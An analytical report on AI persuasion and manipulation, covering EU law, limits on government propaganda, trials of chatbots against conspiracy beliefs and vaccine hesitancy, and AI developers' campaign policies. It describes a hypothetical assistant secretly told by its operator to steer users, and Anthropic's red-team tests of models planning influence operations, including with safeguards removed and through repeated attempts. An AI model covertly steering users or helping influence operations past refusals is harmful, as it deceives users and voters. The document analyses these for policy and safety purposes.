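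Consumer law largely fills this gap. The Commission notes that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not require harm to be significant. Their blacklist also prohibits online shops from hiding that a maker paid for a higher place in search results. A chatbot's recommendations may well count as search results, though this would need testing. An assistant that labels paid recommendations is in a much stronger legal position.

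The leaning assistant has the more obvious manipulative objective, because its operator told it in writing to lean. Users don't know about the lean, so it arguably fits the Commission's definition of a subliminal technique, although the Commission's examples are mostly hidden sounds and images. Whether the distortion is material depends on whether an authority considers one answer, where the influence is slight, or several years of answers.

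Harm is again the hardest condition to satisfy. The woman who asked about a care home might look after her father herself, become exhausted and fall ill. That would be a recognised harm to an identifiable person, but an authority would have to connect it to the order of the points in one answer. Most users would have no comparable harm to report. Consumer law helps much less here because it protects people's decisions as customers. The EU's political advertising rules don't cover chatbots.

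The assistant does badly on Shaheed's factors, with only harm in doubt. Its users haven't consented to the lean, the operator conceals it, and one company has far more power over the conversation than any user of its product. An authority that wanted to act under Article 5 would do best to look for users the lean had harmed in a way the Commission recognises, such as patients it had steered away from treatment.

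## Extra limits on governments and health agencies

The criteria so far apply to companies and ministries alike, but most democracies also hold the state to rules that no company or party has to follow. Suppose a governing party runs an advertisement saying that its childcare law has helped 400,000 families, which is true, and that the opposition would repeal it. Few people would call this improper. If the ministry for families ran the same advertisement under its own name, it would probably break official rules in the United States, Germany and Britain.

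### Why a ministry may say less than a party

One reason for stricter limits on governments is that they spend taxes, including those of people who would vote against them, whereas a political party spends what its supporters give it. This reason is weak on its own, because taxes pay for many things that some taxpayers oppose, and Germany, among others, subsidises political parties from public funds.

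A ministry also has power over its audience. A mother who depends on child benefit may not feel free to argue with a message from the office that pays it. The office also holds records about her that no party could lawfully get.

The most important reason for extra limits on governments is that voters are supposed to choose the government. If a government can use its office to shape the opinions voters use to judge it, their choice means less. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on this idea in a 1966 ruling on party finance. According to the headnotes in bpb's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur Parteienfinanzierung* (1966), the formation of the people's will must run from the people to the organs of the state, not the other way round.

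Taken literally, this would stop a government from defending anything it did. Voters can't judge a pension reform that nobody has explained to them, and if the state kept silent, they would hear mainly from the lobby with the most money. In practice, these countries let ministries explain policy but not campaign for the people who made it. Ministers can still campaign as party politicians, with the party's money.

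### The American rule against covert propaganda

In the United States, annual spending laws forbid federal agencies to use their funds for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reads this as a ban on three things. *Self-aggrandisement* is publicity that inflates the importance of an agency or its officials. *Purely partisan* material is designed to help a party or candidate. *Covert propaganda* is material that an agency produces without revealing its role to the audience.

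GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) describes the leading modern example of covert propaganda. In 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promoted a proposed rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at the same time. The EPA wrote the message, which read in part "I support EPA's efforts to protect it for my health", and asked the public to sign up. On 29 September, the message appeared on 980 accounts, with about 1.8 million friends and followers in total.

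The EPA argued that it had hidden nothing, since its name was on the sign-up page and the message linked to its website. GAO replied that the 980 supporters were only conduits for a message meant for their friends. Those friends had no way to tell that an agency had written it and would have thought that someone they knew was speaking independently. GAO had reached the same conclusion in 2004 about ready-made news videos that a health agency supplied to television stations, because viewers didn't know who had made the videos, even though the stations did.

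GAO cleared another part of the campaign, in which the EPA also wrote posts for the public to share. Those posts ended with the agency's Twitter handle, @EPAWater, which GAO held was enough to identify the source. GAO also rejected the charge of self-aggrandisement. Although the EPA had called its rule "great news" for public health, GAO found that the agency's aim was to promote the rule, not to win praise for itself.

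This is a strict standard. The supporters were real, had freely agreed to post the message, and may well have believed it. GAO never suggested that the message was false. A trade union that wrote the same kind of post for its members would have broken no such rule.

Enforcement is much weaker than the limits themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the EPA to work out what the prohibited conduct had cost and report it as unlawful spending. The EPA (2016) replied that the alleged violation depended on "a disputed question of law".

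### German and British limits on campaigning from office

Before the 1976 election, West Germany's federal government paid for advertisements and large numbers of brochures about its achievements, and the governing parties used some of the brochures in their campaigns. The opposition Christian Democrats complained to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in their favour on 2 March 1977 (BVerfGE 44, 125).

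The court distinguished public information from partisan intervention in an election. According to a note by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the court allowed the government to set out its present and future policies, explain unpopular measures, and tell people in plain language what laws contain. A publication starts to look like electioneering when it praises the governing parties or disparages the opposition, when it is more advertising than information, or when the government publishes more as the vote approaches. In the final months before an election, the government may not publish reports on its own successes, even accurate ones.

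Later rulings extended the rule. Staatsgerichtshof Bremen (1983), the constitutional court of a German state, applied it to the state's government. In 2015, outside any election campaign, the federal education minister used her ministry's website to say that people should show the "red card" to the right-wing party AfD, which had planned a demonstration under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". In its *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), the Constitutional Court held that the state must stay neutral between parties outside campaigns too, and that official criticism likely to deter people from a political event infringes the party's right to equal treatment. The government may answer its critics on the facts, but it has no right to attack them in the way they attacked it.

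Britain relies more on official guidance. The Government Communication Service, the professional body for communications staff in ministries, requires government communication to be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical". It must also concern the government's responsibilities, justify its cost, and be neither party political nor easy to mistake for party material. Ministries pause most campaigns during the pre-election period before a general election, although essential public information can continue. In 2024, that period began on 25 May, before the vote on 4 July.

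Parliament has barred ministers and publicly funded bodies from publishing material about a referendum question in the 28 days before the vote. In April 2016, the government began delivering a £9.3 million leaflet to households that explained why it wanted Britain to stay in the European Union. The leaflet was lawful because the restricted period did not start until 27 May.

That case shows the weakness of rules that apply only in the pre-election period. They restrain a burst of advertising, but a state that slanted an assistant's answers for three years would have had most of its influence before that period began. The German duty of neutrality and the American rule about hidden sources apply for all three years.

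### What AI conversations do to health and conspiracy beliefs

Health agencies have the strongest claim to persuade. Measles isn't a partisan issue, the evidence on established vaccines is much firmer than that for most policies, and one family's decision affects other people's children. AI might also help by answering parents' doubts, since few doctors have time to address them all.

Much of the enthusiasm for using AI this way began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the experiment, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against their reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

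*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern after the researchers found that they had screened participants inconsistently (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected data, released in September 2026, include 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 that Bengio and colleagues tabulate. The findings held up in the researchers' own reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

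The same team repeated the result and looked for its cause in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell about as much when the AI's replies were half as long, when the AI was told only to inform, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

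For a health agency, the most useful finding is that the AI still worked when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a warning about intent halved the effect, but the warning also revealed that the campaign had ordered the bot to hide its aim. Together, the two results suggest that learning about the concealment caused some of that drop, though the subjects differed. In the first study, only 132 people were told of the AI's aim, and the researchers planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss.

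Trials on vaccines have been less encouraging, mainly because they compared the AI with existing health material, not just with no information. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, report the University of Pennsylvania trial mentioned earlier. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to a chatbot, their government's leaflet, or nothing. The leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, the chatbot by 0.48, and a version with shorter, chattier replies by 0.33.

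After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a detectable effect (0.17). None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, many of them without finishing the conversation.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports similar results from a larger trial in October 2025. The researchers gave 7,368 Americans a persuasive conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a government brochure or an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive conversation raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points out of 100 for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The differences between the AI and the brochure were not statistically significant, though the AI produced more very large changes. An automated check rated only 0.4% of the AI's 15,559 claims as medically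 inaccurate, so at least in this trial it did not persuade people by misinforming them.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a study in China, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Parents of girls in 90 school classes got a purpose-built chatbot for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes got only the usual local promotion.

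| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Appointment booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Asked a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate (before → after) | 74.3% → 70.9% | 72.1% → 68.1% |

Most parents were already willing, and the chatbot seems to have helped some of them act, perhaps by answering practical questions about safety, age and cost. The last row suggests that it didn't win over unwilling parents. The researchers did not test a good leaflet, which might have done as well.

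In these trials, a chatbot did about as well as a clear leaflet at encouraging vaccination, and accurate information, which an agency can give openly, helped most. This weakens one argument for giving health agencies special freedom to persuade. An agency could more plausibly claim that lives depended on letting it use aggressive or hidden methods if a chatbot raised vaccination far more than anything else could.

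### When the official view changes

The case for health persuasion assumes that the agency is right. In February 2020, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective at protecting ordinary people from the coronavirus. Five weeks later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth masks for everyone. A chatbot built to persuade people that the February advice was right would have had to persuade them of the opposite in April, and some of them would reasonably have stopped listening.

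Agencies have a reason to say how sure they are, and AI can do that. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when investigators had published little. In both experiments, people's belief in their own conspiracy theories fell about 7 points out of 100 more than after an unrelated conversation, and 5.6 and 6.5 points more than after reading a list of the known facts.

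After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and trust in credible sources than it does with older conspiracy theories. Urging caution is honest when little is known. But the same conversation would also have worked on someone who correctly suspected a cover-up, and a government that advises people to wait for the official account has its own interest in the delay.

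Politics can also change an official view. In November 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. Large studies in several countries have found no link. If a chatbot had been set up to follow the agency's website, its answer would have changed overnight and still carried the CDC's authority. So a developer can't safely exempt an agency from review just because it is a health agency. It would be better to check whether the agency's claims match the wider evidence, including the positions of other countries' health authorities.

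Agencies are also tempted to frighten people. In March 2020, behavioural scientists advising the British government wrote that complacent people needed to feel more personally threatened, and suggested "hard-hitting emotional messaging". Some fear was justified, but the advisers wanted people to be frightened enough to comply, which may have been much more frightened than the risk warranted for a healthy 20-year-old, for example. An agency can avoid this by telling each group how great its own risk is, which is easier to do with a chatbot than with a poster.

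### Covert campaigns and what exposure costs

The US military abandoned openness altogether in its campaign against China's Covid vaccine. According to a Reuters investigation published in June 2024, the military ran fake social media accounts in the Philippines from 2020 to mid-2021. The accounts posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first available there. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on X. A Pentagon official acknowledged the campaign and said that China had been falsely blaming the United States for the virus.

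The campaign would fail nearly every criterion in the earlier sections, and it told people to distrust a vaccine during a pandemic to discredit a rival state. Yet the American rule on covert propaganda didn't forbid it, because the spending laws only cover propaganda "within the United States". The rule protects American voters from their own government but doesn't protect Filipinos. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect elections, but not if hidden influence wrongs the people it is used on.

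Nobody has measured how many Filipinos refused vaccination because of these posts. There is better evidence from Pakistan that exposing a covert operation can harm real vaccination programmes. In 2011, the CIA used a fake hepatitis B vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann estimated that, after the press revealed this, child vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist parties, compared with districts with less.

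An AI experiment supports the same conclusion. Costello and colleagues had a model with its safeguards removed argue for conspiracy theories, then told participants that it had misled them and used a second conversation to correct its false claims. Belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction both exposed the deceit and supplied new facts, so it's unclear which lowered belief more. Even so, a ministry shouldn't assume that it will keep what it gained by deception once people find out.

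Disclosing a chatbot's sponsor may even increase trust in it. A researcher on the Chinese trial told DW that parents tended to trust the chatbot particularly when credible health institutions introduced it.

### Governments already using AI on their own public

Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve governments that put their own name on the material but said less about the AI.

In May 2025, a commission led by Kennedy published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS discovered that the report cited studies that do not exist, and *The Washington Post* then found traces of OpenAI's tools in some of the report's web links. The White House blamed "formatting issues".

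In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph in which Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested after a protest at a Minnesota church, appeared to be sobbing. The homeland security secretary had already posted a version in which her face was calm, and news organisations concluded that someone had used AI to alter the White House's version. When asked about it, the White House referred reporters to a spokesman's post saying that "the memes will continue".

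The same month, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had an official inventory of its AI tools that listed video generators from Google and Adobe for making and editing public material. The department was then posting many videos supporting mass deportation.

The closest case to the ministry's false citizens is from the Philippines. In June 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to a marketing company, Comm&Sense, that had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments for TikTok and Facebook. Many praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or attacked his vice-president. OpenAI did not name a client, so the case doesn't prove that the government was behind the comments.

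| Use | Told the public who was behind it | Told the public about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| America.gov chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Report on children's health | Yes | No |
| Altered photograph | Yes | No |
| Homeland Security videos | Yes | In an inventory of the department's tools |
| Philippine comments | No | No |

The list is probably unrepresentative, because a government that hides its role well won't appear on it, but it does show a gap in the American rule. The White House posted the altered photograph from its own account, so it wasn't covert, although it misled people about how a woman had behaved. Britain's rules would have dealt with it better, because the Government Communication Service tells staff in its generative AI policy not to alter existing material in a way that replaces its original meaning.

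### The vaccine chatbot, the false citizens and the family-size drama

The vaccine chatbot does well under all three countries' rules because the agency names itself, explains a policy within its responsibilities and doesn't help a party. But even a remark to parents that the minister's leadership had made the vaccine free would promote an official, and in the months before an election a German court might treat this as campaigning.

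The agency could also repeat the EPA's mistake by asking parents to paste the chatbot's answers into their school's group chat, worded as if each parent had written them. The other parents would think a friend had looked into the matter. The agency could solve this by ending each answer with its name, as @EPAWater did.

The ministry's fake citizens are a clearer violation than what the EPA did, because the EPA's supporters were real people. The truth of the posts is no defence, since the American rule also covers true statements. In Germany, accurate posts about falling crime would count as reports of the government's success if they appeared shortly before an election. A developer would also have good reason to stop a political party from running the same accounts. It has a further reason to stop a ministry, because citizens are paying for accounts meant to influence how they judge the officials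 behind them.

The rules are least helpful with the family-size drama, but there is an American precedent. In the late 1990s, Congress paid for anti-drug advertising and required television networks to donate matching airtime. The White House's drug policy office let the networks donate less if they put anti-drug storylines into programmes such as *ER*. After the press reported this, the Federal Communications Commission's staff concluded in December 2000 that the networks should have told viewers about the sponsor. The family-size drama could meet that objection with an opening title naming its sponsor.

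Neither the German rule nor the British standard would settle whether a state should try to change how many children people want. The German rule protects competition between parties, and a drama about large families may not favour any party. The British standard comes closer, because a story written to produce a desire is hardly "objective and explanatory". But Britain has also paid for emotional films against drink-driving, and few people think it should have used only statistics.

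A drunk driver endangers other people, so the state has a reason to change his attitude that he would have to accept if he were the pedestrian. How many children a couple wants is much more their own business. A government that believes the country needs more births to pay for its pensions can say so, offer cheaper childcare and let voters judge the plan. When it uses a story to try to make people want larger families, it is trying to change the preferences that its family policy is supposed to serve. Parliament should at least debate and approve that aim in public before the ministry commissions a script.

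## What AI developers allow political campaigns to do

Even if Parliament approved the drama, the ministry's writers would need an AI model whose developer permitted the work. Developers set conditions in usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up. These policies can be stricter than the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written detailed rules on campaigning, and in 2024 both banned it. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI still banned it, while Anthropic allowed most campaigning that didn't deceive anyone.

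### OpenAI's ban on scaled messages

OpenAI's ban dates back to at least March 2023, according to Futurism. Ahead of the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it was still trying to learn how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion" and would not let people build campaigning or lobbying applications until it knew more.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still includes the ban. The latest version took effect on 20 November, 17 days after the midterms. That revision dealt with training rival models, protecting children and high-stakes uses, and OpenAI's list of changes includes nothing on campaigning.

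Campaign workers need to know what a ban on "political campaigning" covers to tell whether they can use ChatGPT to plan a rally. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines it as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule covers direct and implied advocacy by any user, including a supporter with no tie to the campaign.

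OpenAI allows campaigns to use its models to write internal memos, summarise polls, analyse data for budgets and policy, brainstorm slogans, and draft or edit a speech that a person will deliver. Campaigns may not use the models to write campaign emails, texts or social media posts. They also may not use them to write messages for particular individuals or segments of the electorate, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", or ask them which voter should get which message. The help page also prohibits public campaign chatbots, which would include the texting agents used in the midterms.

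OpenAI seems to use "scaled" to mean how much of the writing and sending a model does in place of people, rather than the size of the audience. A campaign may use a model to draft a speech that the candidate reads to five million people on television, but not to write 500 emails. OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages count as scaled, and some permitted tasks resemble prohibited ones. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists translation among the things campaigns may do, but translating a leaflet into six languages for distribution looks a lot like adapting a scaled message.

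### How Anthropic narrowed its ban

Anthropic's 2024 rule was broader than OpenAI's current one. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited customers from advocating for a candidate, party, issue or position, and from soliciting votes or financial contributions. Because the rule covered issues, a group campaigning to ban fox hunting could have broken it even when no election was near.

Anthropic narrowed the ban from 15 September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the ban had been broad because nobody knew how AI-generated content might influence democratic processes, but that users had since complained that it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new version prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes. It also kept the ban on voter targeting that Anthropic had added in May 2024, which by September 2025 covered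 personalised campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data.

Anthropic has now dropped the targeting ban too. It announced the change on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). The ban therefore still applied on election day. Anthropic apparently dropped it because it could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). These notices tell voters how to correct a fault, such as a missing signature, in time for their ballot to count. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) reports that Anthropic still prohibits deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data.

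While it loosened the rule on targeting, Anthropic brought its rules on deception together and extended them. A statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) says that the new section covers deceptive activity of any kind, "whether political or commercial". Under the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not:

- use fake personas, accounts or organisations to mislead people about who is speaking, how widely a view is held, or whether they are talking to a human;
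- conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion or officials;
- spread content through supposedly independent outlets to hide its common source;
- plant material that misrepresents its origin in the sources from which search engines and AI systems draw answers.

The last rule would apply to the sponsor who sets up fifty bland websites so that chatbots will repeat their content. The 2025 version did not mention that practice, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*.

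The current policy also prohibits automated calls and messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. A public chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in its interface.

### Five hundred fundraising emails

Suppose a candidate for a state legislature wants to raise money from 500 past donors. Her staff group them by occupation and ask an AI model to write each person an email about the policies most relevant to their work. The emails name the campaign and make only true claims, and a staff member checks and signs each one.

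OpenAI's rules forbid these emails because they are segmented campaign messages, even if a person reviews them. If the staff had also asked the model to decide which donors should hear about which policy, they would have broken a second rule. They could ask it for talking points and then telephone all 500 people, because a person would deliver the words.

Anthropic's 2024 policy would have forbidden the request because it solicited financial contributions. The 2025 version would probably have forbidden it too, because the staff used data about individuals to tailor the appeals, though the campaign could have sent everyone the same email.

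The current policy appears to allow the emails, provided the campaign obtained its data properly. It is less clear whether they break the rule against automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. A person has checked and signed the emails, so they probably don't count as automated, but an AI wrote them and the recipients don't know that. Anthropic doesn't define "automated", so a cautious campaign might add a line saying that an AI wrote the email.

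Other large developers have written less about campaigns. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI bars using its models to impersonate someone deceptively, mislead people about democratic processes, or deceive people by passing off AI output as purely human work. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in 2025, prohibits disinformation, fake online engagement and presenting the models' output as human. The January 2025 acceptable use policy from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was shorter and more general. None of the three policies specifically addressed honest campaigning.

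| Policy | Are the 500 emails allowed? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | No | No segmented campaign messages |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No | No soliciting of contributions |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Probably not | No targeting from individual data |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Probably | No deception or hidden sponsor |
| Google, December 2024 | Probably | No deception |
| Meta (Llama 4), 2025 | Probably, if nobody claims that a human wrote them | No deception |
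| xAI, January 2025 | Probably | No specific rule on campaigns |

The two main developers differ in the same way on the campaign texting agent. OpenAI forbids it outright, while Anthropic allows it if the agent says that it is an AI. It is less clear whether Anthropic's rules allow the agent to score each voter. They prohibit rating people on their "trustworthiness or social behavior" without telling them or getting their consent. How warmly someone feels about a candidate is arguably neither of these, but a score based on a 40-minute conversation may reflect much more than that.

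### Scale or deception

OpenAI now justifies its ban by saying that the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI. It gave a different reason in 2024, and the change is understandable. Research since then suggests that personal data adds little to a well-written message, which partly eases the original worry. But it also suggests that conversations with an AI can shift political opinions considerably without personal data. A rule against deception would leave most of that persuasive power in place. If the concern is the power itself, it makes sense to limit how many people a campaign can reach with it.

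A rule about scale is also much easier to enforce. The developer can see that a customer has requested 500 emails for a candidate. It doesn't have to rule on disputed claims or risk seeming partisan.

The main objection is that the rule stops a lot of harmless work. Well-funded campaigns can pay writers to produce the 500 emails, but a first-time candidate with two volunteers often can't. The rule also treats politics more strictly than commerce, since a drinks company may have the same model write 500 versions of its advertisement. And campaigns can avoid the rule by using a developer other than OpenAI.

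OpenAI also hasn't said what would have to happen before it lifted the ban. A temporary precaution is easier to defend if the developer says what evidence it is waiting for, such as a trial measuring how much AI messages sent at scale change actual votes.

Anthropic's current rule comes closer to what people find objectionable about manipulation. It prohibits campaigns from posing as ordinary citizens or hiding their sponsors, but allows an honest campaign to write to its supporters. Dropping the targeting ban probably does little harm, since a separate rule still covers the most objectionable kind of targeting, which exploits people's weaknesses. That rule prohibits deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including on the basis of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, though its examples, such as predatory lending, are commercial.

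The rule's weakness is that deception often happens after the model has written the text. If a customer asks for 200 comments in favour of a new airport, Anthropic usually can't see whether the comments are posted under one name or 200.

A rule about scale has enforcement problems too. After OpenAI published its 2024 rule, the Mozilla Foundation took about five minutes to generate personalised advertisements for the American election with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Mozilla concluded that OpenAI didn't appear to be enforcing its policy. That was one simple experiment, and OpenAI says its detection and enforcement have improved since 2024.

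The two rules suit different purposes. OpenAI's defines the business the company wants to stay out of, and it doesn't imply that an honest fundraising email manipulates anyone. A detector of illicit influence that used this rule would wrongly flag such emails.

### Anthropic's election tests

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports the results of several tests. The first used 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

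Including legitimate requests was a good decision, because a model that refused everything political would have scored only 50%.

The second, harder test used simulated conversations in which a user worked step by step towards an influence operation, as a real operator might. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time.

Even with these scores, a developer can't rely on refusals alone, because a determined operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. At 10% per attempt, it would be about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single inappropriate response may be of little use to the operator. Anthropic also monitors models in use, so someone who kept trying might lose their account.

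Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without a human prompting them. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models to complete more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

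So refusals, rather than a lack of ability, now prevent these two models from doing most of the tasks. This makes the safeguards more important, and a model of similar ability without them would be a more serious problem.

Anthropic wrote the tests, decided what counted as an appropriate response and reported the scores. It has a commercial interest in good results, though it published the lower score of 90%. It released the method and data for a separate test of political even-handedness, on which the two models scored 95% and 96%, so that others could repeat that test. It announced no such release for the 600 election prompts.

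Even an honest self-report can't show how well a model handles requests that its developer didn't think of. Sorting prompts into harmful and legitimate also leaves out requests on which reasonable reviewers would disagree, such as the 500 emails. A score of 100% may therefore partly reflect how clear the examples were. Akbulut and colleagues' judge of manipulative cues scored high partly for the same reason.

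The correct response to a request can also change when a developer revises its policy. In April, Anthropic scored its models against a policy that banned personalised voter targeting, and it has since lifted that ban. A model that learned to refuse such requests may now be refusing legitimate ones. Outsiders could check this fairly cheaply by writing several hundred borderline requests, having people from different parties label them under the current policy, and publishing how each developer's models respond.

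### How the models themselves should behave

Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published long documents on how their models should behave, and both address manipulation.

Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but it shouldn't produce content aimed at manipulating the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. This draws the line at targeting, whereas the company's help page draws it at scale, and the two can conflict. Suppose a volunteer asks for one letter to persuade the Catholics in her street to support a school levy. That is hardly a scaled campaign, but it is aimed at a demographic group, so whether the Model Spec allows it depends on whether tailoring a letter to Catholics manipulates them. A manager who wants one speech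 turned into 500 identical emails for the general public would break the usage policy, even though the emails aren't targeted.

The Model Spec also covers the model's own influence on users. OpenAI says the model should avoid manipulating users or concealing relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction. The Model Spec also counts selective emphasis as steering. The leaning assistant's answer about the care home would fail this standard even though every sentence in it was true.

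In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. As a test for manipulation, it adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

This is the publicity principle applied to a model instead of a government. It rules out the covert goals that researchers gave their chatbots in several experiments but, like the original, does not rule out manipulation that the manipulator would willingly admit. It also works only if the model is aware of what it is doing. If training has given Claude a slight moral lean that it doesn't recognise, Claude has nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

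The honesty rules in Claude's constitution apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. When a campaign asks for a one-sided speech, the campaign and Claude both know that Claude is writing on request, so the speech isn't a lie by Claude. Whether Claude should write it depends on the harm it might do and on the usage policy. The rules that protect users from manipulation by Claude therefore don't automatically protect the voters who hear the speech.

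### Persuasion in the frontier safety frameworks

Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if a model passes a set threshold. These frameworks cover how persuasive a model is, but not who may use it or for what purpose.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the revised criteria for severe harm. The company said it would address the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

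OpenAI's campaigning ban has a broader role than its wording suggests, because it is one of three measures that replaced a formal threshold. If OpenAI lifted the ban to let honest campaigns use its models, it would have a good reason to reconsider the threshold.

Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and doing so would probably cause severe harm. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how a developer might measure these abilities, but also how difficult that is, because the results varied so much between countries and topics.

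It is hard to say which company was right. The known effects of AI persuasion are moderate and tend to fade, which supports OpenAI's view that persuasion shouldn't be grouped with biological weapons. But thresholds are meant for future models, and a company that stops tracking an ability may be late to notice when it grows. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Google have both signed, reduces the practical difference by requiring both companies to assess harmful manipulation.

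### Value campaigns outside elections

OpenAI's definition of campaigning covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it doesn't cover the family-size drama, which promotes none of these. OpenAI also bans lobbying, but the help page doesn't define it. A general rule prohibits using OpenAI's services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, but OpenAI doesn't define manipulation, and most of the disagreement is about that definition.

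Anthropic's rules cover more here. If the state hid that it had paid for the drama, it would probably break the rule on hidden sponsorship, provided the wish for children counts as "public opinion". Disclosing the funding in an opening title would remove that problem. A separate clause bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". This clause closely resembles the EU's ban but doesn't require harm. Like the EU's ban, it might miss a campaign that had so far changed only what people cared about.

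A rule that Anthropic wrote to prevent bad medical advice also limits how the vaccine chatbot can persuade parents. Anthropic classes recommending a medical treatment to an individual as high-risk, and requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before the individual receives it. General information is exempt, so a chatbot that explains how the measles vaccine works needs no reviewer, but one that tells a mother to get her son vaccinated this week may well need one. An agency that wants to persuade thousands of parents individually could hardly have a nurse check every reply.

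### Government customers

Anthropic may contractually adapt its restrictions to the "public mission and legal authorities" of certain government customers, if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant partners exceptions case by case, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as its example. One reason for this flexibility is that an agency investigating foreign propaganda might need a model to imitate it.

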